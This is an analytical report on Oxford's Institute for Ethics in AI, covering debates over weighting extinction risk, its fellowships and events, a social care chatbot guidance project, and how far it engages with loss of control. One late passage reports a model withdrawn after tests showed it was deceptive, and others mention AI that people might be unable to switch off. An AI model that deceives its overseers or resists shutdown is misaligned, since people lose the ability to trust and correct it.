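Curran's objection is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on when people live. In her main example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients or halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill a hundred million people within their own lifetimes. She thinks he must save the patients, even though halving the risk would save 50 lives on average.

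On her view, the size of each person's gain matters. You needn't accept a one-in-ten chance of death to save a stranger, so a claim to avoid a risk that large can be weighed against a claim to avoid certain death. Somewhere between one in ten and one in a million, the risk becomes too small for such claims to count. If a treaty reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, everyone alive would gain a one-in-ten better chance of survival, and under limited aggregation those claims could add up. The safeguard in the earlier example gives each person only one chance in 10,000, so those claims might not count. Her argument is therefore a bigger problem for a donor who pays for a small reduction in risk than for governments that could remove much of a serious one.

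If we count only living people, however, a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of them would be almost as bad as extinction, and Parfit's enormous difference between the two wars would shrink to the deaths of the last 80 million people. Geruso and Spears project that 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born. Extinction would then end or prevent between three and five times as many lives as there are people alive today, which would make it much worse than a catastrophe humanity survived, but not astronomically worse.

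Tasioulas's humanistic ethics could give extinction some extra weight without counting future lives, because extinction would also end every language, art and science, and leave everything people have begun unfinished. Someone who thinks there are many distinct values can regard that as a loss in itself, but would have no reason to let it override every other value. Ober and Tasioulas were therefore right to connect the most extreme claims about extinction with a disputed theory of value, though the danger to people now alive doesn't depend on that theory.

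## Fellowships, public events and the place of existential risk in them

David Thorstad and Emma Curran are unusual at the Institute for Ethics in AI because they both write about whether preventing extinction should come before other aims. Whom an institute chooses to pay, house and invite is good evidence of its priorities, because its places are limited. The institute has made many such choices since 2020, most of them public.

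### Posts, scholarships and visits

The Institute for Ethics in AI lists six postdoctoral fellows, who work on children's agency, criminal justice, the regulation of AI in high-risk civilian uses, trustworthy AI, artificial minds, and mixed groups of people and AI agents. It also lists eight doctoral scholars: three in computer science, three in philosophy, one in law and one in population health. Their topics include automated construction contracts and the harm caused by violations of intimate privacy. None of the 14 research descriptions mentions existential risk, superintelligence or loss of control, though two or three sentences can leave a lot out.

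Established scholars and practitioners can apply to spend nine weeks of a term in Oxford. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Visiting Fellowship in Ethics of AI (2026/27)* (2025), the institute provides free accommodation, an economy air fare, a networking allowance and a desk, but no stipend. Visitors must live in Oxford, attend events and present their research. The institute prefers applicants who would find it hard to come without its help. The lack of a stipend may work against that aim, since the visit is easiest for someone whose university keeps paying them.

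Seth Lazar, an Australian philosopher who works on AI, visited the institute in early 2023, according to MINT Research's *University of Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI*. Alysia Blackham of Melbourne Law School came in autumn 2025 and spoke about how workers can use AI to advance equality. Thorstad visited in summer 2026.

### Seminars, lectures and courses

The lunchtime seminars are mainly for Oxford academics to present unfinished work, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Lunchtime Research Seminars*. They took place every Wednesday of term in early 2025. A year later the institute planned them only for alternate weeks, according to *Institute for Ethics in AI lunchtime seminars* on OxTalks, the university's listing of talks. The colloquia are longer evening events, usually two a term, and mostly feature better-known guests. Stuart Russell and Ruth Chang both gave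 one in February 2025.

Josiah Ober gave the Institute's first annual lecture, on Aristotle. Alondra Nelson gave the 2023 lecture, and the Stanford historian Jessica Riskin gave the 2025 lecture, on the history of ideas about artificial and natural intelligence. The Human-Centered AI Lab has its own annual lecture. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the first in late 2024, on a theory of what makes humans unique, according to the Cosmos Institute's *The 2026 Cosmos Lecture*. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave the next in May 2026.

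The institute also runs activities for people who don't attend academic talks. Caroline Green, its director of research, hosts the podcast *Accelerating AI Ethics*, on which fellows explain their projects. The institute offers executive education in ethical AI leadership, and winners of its Bernard Williams Essay Prize present their work at a seminar.

For 2026–27 the institute is co-sponsoring the *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*, a series titled "What Philosophers, Lawyers, and Political Theorists Should Know About AI Research". Researchers from Oxford and London are due to give non-technical talks, with funding from the Hewlett Foundation. Edward Harcourt and Chang are two of the three convenors. The speakers include Carissa Véliz and Philipp Koralus from the institute, and Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind who works on alignment.

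### The Accelerator Fellowship Programme

The institute launched its Accelerator Fellowship Programme in March 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme* (2025) describes a five-year programme that Green leads, with guidance from Nigel Shadbolt and funding from the Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation. The programme aims to influence regulation, industry practice and public awareness. The announcement lists bias, privacy, accountability and transparency as the problems.

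By October 2026 the Accelerator Fellowship Programme listed 15 past and present fellows. The table shows nine of them.

| Fellow | Background | Subject on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Joy Buolamwini (first cohort) | Computer scientist, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League | Bias in AI systems |
| Alondra Nelson (first cohort) | Former acting head of the White House science office | Putting ethical frameworks into practice |
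| Yuval Shany (first cohort) | International lawyer | Digital human rights |
| Cass Sunstein (first cohort) | Legal scholar at Harvard | AI's predictions and people's aversion to them |
| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's first digital minister | Digital democracy |
| Angela Oduor Lungati | Head of the open-source organisation Ushahidi | Sharing data that communities collect |
| Kit Green | Artist and performer | AI in therapy and elder care |
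| Marietje Schaake | Writer on technology and democracy | No project stated |
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist | No project stated |

Several fellows have produced work for people outside universities. The Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *All Pages* lists a report by Buolamwini and her organisation on facial recognition at American airports, her world tour with the documentary *Coded Bias*, and a collaboration with the BBC on young people's trust in AI.

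Most of this work is about people whom AI already affects, and the selection rules make that likely to continue. The Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *Join us* asks for projects that are already in development, with partners and a delivery plan. It excludes early-stage proposals and those "focused solely on blue-skies research". Each project must also fit at least one of the institute's research priorities. A campaigner with evidence about facial recognition would do well, but a theorist who wanted a year to study how to control a future superintelligence would probably fail. The rules don't exclude catastrophic risk altogether, since someone with a worked-out scheme for reporting serious AI accidents might succeed.

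The programme offered three or four places for 2026–27, and closed applications three days early because it had received so many. Successful applicants get £2,000 a month for six or twelve months. They can work remotely, with no set hours and no formal supervision. Applicants with a doctorate need at least two peer-reviewed publications and a research grant, while others need at least seven years' professional standing. These terms are for applicants and may differ for senior fellows such as Russell.

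The programme also took up the dispute over whether AI companies may train their models on books, music and pictures without paying their creators. In May 2025, Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, hosted the programme's second workshop on AI and creativity at Westminster. The participants looked for collective solutions on copyright and on provenance, or how to record where a work came from. An Oxford consultation on the subject concluded that the government must not pit the creative industries against big technology companies.

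### Chatbots in social care

Green's work on social care is the best example of the institute's work on a practical problem reaching a government document. Adult social care is help with daily life for older, disabled or ill people. By early 2024, some care providers were using chatbots to write care plans and meeting notes. That February, the University of Oxford (2024) reported that there were no guidelines on how care providers, families, software developers or people receiving care should use them.

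Suppose a care worker pastes a resident's medical history into a public chatbot and asks for a care plan. She has given private information to a company, perhaps without the resident's consent. The plan may also leave out his penicillin allergy, and if she is busy she may not notice.

On 1 February 2024, representatives of thirty organisations and individuals met at Reuben College, Oxford. Green had organised the meeting with the college, the Digital Care Hub and a consultancy. The Institute for Ethics in AI published the resulting statement, which 26 bodies endorsed. These included care homes, charities, a hospice, local government bodies and software suppliers. They agreed that AI should mainly help people give better care and help those who receive it lead more autonomous lives, and that any definition of responsible use must recognise human rights and trusting relationships. They set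 themselves six months to write a shared framework.

Care workers from England, Wales and Scotland held their own meeting at the college that May and wrote a separate statement, The Careworkers' Charity's *Careworkers’ guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024). Their involvement mattered because managers and software suppliers may not know where staff are tempted to take shortcuts. It also fits John Tasioulas's view that the people who live with a technology should help decide how others use it.

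The framework took about a year instead of six months. In March 2025 the project held a summit in Oxford with 150 participants, including the minister for social care. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The AI in Social Care Summit 2025*, more than 70 people and organisations had contributed by then. They published guidance, a call to action, a pledge for technology suppliers and a white paper. The Institute's *AI in Social Care White Paper* (2025) focuses on generative AI because it is widely available and many new products are coming onto the market, but its definition of responsible use also covers other kinds of AI.

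The group also wanted changes from the government, including national technology standards that match the law and ethical principles, according to the Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *AI in Social Care Summit*. Care England's *Wrap-Up of the Ethics in AI Summit at Oxford University* says that Britain had no official guidance on AI in social care and that many systems did not receive the scrutiny that medical devices do.

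The group eventually got much of what it wanted. On 23 October 2026 the institute announced that the project's documents had become part of the government guidance for social care. The project had also led to a new AI Alliance in Care, where people share what they have learned.

This is a substantial result for a small team in less than three years. But guidance improves care only if busy staff follow it, and the institute's updates cover documents and meetings, not changes in how residents live. Comparing care homes that follow the guidance with homes that don't would show whether it works.

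The project had advantages that work on loss of control would lack. The people at risk could come to the meetings, the harms were already visible, and a single government could adopt the results. Part of the method would still transfer, since AI companies, hospital managers and engineers who run power grids could meet in the same way to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and whom to tell.

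### How often the events concern existential risk

The term cards published by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy list 65 of the institute's events between autumn 2020 and March 2025. In the table below, an event counts as relevant if its title or abstract is mainly about existential risk, loss of control, superintelligence or alignment. Each year runs from October to the following summer.

| Academic year | Events listed | Relevant events | Terms without a card |
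|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 9 | 0 | None |
| 2021–22 | 13 | 0 | None |
| 2022–23 | 11 | 0 | None |
| 2023–24 | 13 | 1 | Summer |
| 2024–25 | 19 | 3 | Summer |
| Total | 65 | 4 | |

The four are Nelson's "Thick Alignment", a talk on uncertainty and "value-alignment" by the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix, Gabriel's "AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims", and Russell's colloquium, "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". Russell's title contains none of the key terms, but his abstract was about people losing control of machines. A possible fifth, "AI Safety: Whose Problem is it Anyway?", is borderline because the term AI safety also covers ordinary faults.

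About 6 per cent of the events were relevant, and only Russell's had a title or abstract showing that it was about machines escaping human control. By comparison, 13 of the 65 titles refer to law, rights, regulation or democracy.

These figures are probably too low, because the term cards give no abstracts and omit some events. They leave out Shannon Vallor's March 2023 seminar, whose abstract on OxTalks proposed a new way of thinking about AI and existential risk. They also leave out a seminar on alignment that the philosopher Alex London gave that May, which OxTalks lists among Tasioulas's events. Adding these two raises the 2022–23 figure from 0 of 11 to 2 of 13, so interest in these subjects did not begin with Nelson's lecture. But the cards also omit events on other topics, such as a November 2024 colloquium on digital regulation, so adding only the relevant ones would exaggerate their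 share.

A talk can also go well beyond its abstract. In his abstract for the Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture*, Clark mentions "apocalyptic" visions of the future only in passing and calls mental autonomy the greatest challenge, so the lecture would not count under the rule. Yet he told an audience of more than 400 that AI would "soon be more capable than all of us collectively", according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. He also wanted AI development to slow down, but thought international competition stood in the way.

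The institute's events give little evidence that it took over a subject the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) left behind when it closed in April 2024. If it had, relevant events should have become more common, but they went from 3 of 48 before the closure to 3 of 27 afterwards, a small difference that could easily be chance. The term cards alone show a larger increase, from 1 of 46 to 3 of 19, because they leave out two relevant seminars from 2023 and eight events from autumn 2025. Those eight are on the University of Oxford's events list, and none is relevant by title.

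### Two researchers from FHI

FHI took part in the institute's work almost from the start. Two FHI researchers gave the first talk at Peter Millican's second Ethics in AI seminar, on 27 January 2020: Allan Dafoe, who directed FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Carina Prunkl, a philosopher who studied human autonomy.

*2a. AI Governance and Ethics* (Dafoe and Prunkl, 2020) covered far more than extinction. Dafoe explained that governance can mean either how people make decisions or making decisions that are effective, legitimate and inclusive. AI's effects might include lost jobs, damage to democracy and a greater risk of nuclear war. After talking to Millican, he concluded that "the problems we're studying are the same" at his centre and the new institute. He said his centre differed in emphasis because it relied on social science and paid special attention to rivalry between states.

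He used privacy to show how an ethical issue that seems domestic also depends on that rivalry. A European government may want strict privacy rules but fear that they would stop Europe from producing a big technology company of its own. American companies warn that China will win if the government regulates them or breaks them up.

Dafoe thought international control of a dangerous technology was less far-fetched than it sounds. Between the world wars, some people campaigned for an international air force under the League of Nations, so that no single country would have bombers. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union spent months at the United Nations discussing whether to hand over their nuclear materials and weapons. Both efforts failed, but he thought they held lessons for AI. Tasioulas later used Kennedy's test ban treaty to make a similar case.

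Dafoe mentioned AI safety only briefly, saying it was "perhaps" neglected in the conversation. He said that FHI had a group working on it, while his own centre mostly studied politics and international security.

Prunkl's part of the talk was even closer to the institute's interests. She pointed out that AI guidelines often use "autonomy" to mean both personal autonomy, which is acting on beliefs and values that are really your own, and control, which is the ability to direct a system. You may have no control over which song an app recommends next and still be fully autonomous. But an app can change your tastes while being presented as serving them, and people who leave too many decisions to machines may lose the ability to make their own. She thought the danger might not be serious yet but would grow as AI improved. Five years later, Koralus built his proposal for AI assistants around much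 the same fear.

To show how fast AI was advancing, she described typing the title of her paper into an early OpenAI language model, which wrote a passage about the moral responsibilities of robots. OpenAI had held back the full model because it feared misuse, which started an argument among researchers about whether they should always publish their work.

Prunkl later took a research post at the institute. She is no longer on its team page, but Leslye Dias Duran, one of its postdoctoral fellows, works with her on a project about children's agency in the age of AI, so her research on autonomy still has a place there. Dafoe joined Google DeepMind. His centre left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation.

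### What happened to the rest of the work

The work of FHI and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is hard to trace elsewhere in Oxford after they closed. Part of GPI's research moved to the London School of Economics. GPI's influence at the institute remains mainly through Thorstad and Curran, who know the field well but criticise its main project instead of continuing it.

Research on the safety of advanced AI continues in other parts of the university. In *Flying blind into the AI age* (September 2026), Osborne and Barez called for better tools to measure whether advanced AI is safe. Neither is on the institute's team page. Their work overlaps with FHI's interests, but that doesn't mean they took over its projects.

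### Russell's fellowship

Of the 15 Accelerator fellows, only Russell is best known for warning that people could lose control of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell*, he said he cared about existential safety because people will eventually build machines more intelligent than themselves and will then have to keep power over them forever. He is now an emeritus professor at Berkeley and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

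Russell has not softened his views to suit his hosts. In October 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information for its article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The headline is more pessimistic than his 2025 colloquium in Oxford, where he presented machines that defer to people as a way to avoid disaster.

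The programme has not said what Russell will do. Its page describes his career, while Tang's entry mentions digital democracy and Lungati's mentions a specific dataset. The programme's general terms require fellows to write a short summary of their intended research for its website, so Russell's may not have been posted yet. A study of how to test whether a powerful system can be switched off would be new for the institute, while a few public lectures would mostly repeat what he did in 2025.

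### Taking up the concern or hosting it

The institute may have begun to share the concern about catastrophic AI risk, or it may be hosting people who have that concern without changing its own agenda.

Russell's fellowship is the best evidence that the agenda is changing. In February 2025 he was a guest for one evening, and 20 months later he was a senior fellow. Clark and Christopher Summerfield both spoke at the institute in 2026. Summerfield is a research director at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and human agency*. Some people at the Oxford institute are also concerned about catastrophe. Shadbolt, a member of the senior management team, wants more research on AI that improves itself, and Raphaël Millière thinks that models with shallow values could one day help someone cause a catastrophe.

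The institute's fellows and guests also talk about alignment more often than they did in 2020, but they usually mean something different from Russell. Gabriel's title presents alignment as treating people's claims fairly. The title of one of Tang's projects includes the phrase "reimagining AI alignment for relational health". These titles raise good questions about whose interests AI should serve and what it does to relationships, while Russell asks whether people will still be able to correct the system at all. Answering Gabriel's question doesn't settle Russell's, because a very capable machine could start out treating everyone fairly and still become impossible to switch off.

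The posts and scholarships are better evidence of the institute's priorities than the talks, because they commit it for years. None of the 14 junior researchers' descriptions mentions loss of control, and Curran, who has written more directly than other staff about how much weight to give extinction, argues against prioritising it. Everyone at the institute who is best known for fearing a loss of control has come as a guest or on a temporary fellowship. Accelerator projects must fit existing priorities, which also makes it harder for newcomers to change them. Harcourt, describing the agenda in his University of Oxford profile, says that thinking about machines is also an invitation to think about ourselves.

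For now, the evidence better supports the view that the institute hosts people concerned about existential risk but has not changed its agenda. But Harcourt took over only in autumn 2025, and many of the current researchers probably arrived before him, so their topics are weak evidence of whom he will choose. A postdoctoral post or doctoral scholarship on how people could keep control of advanced AI, or a project by Russell that involved the institute's permanent staff, would be a clearer sign of change than another well-attended lecture.
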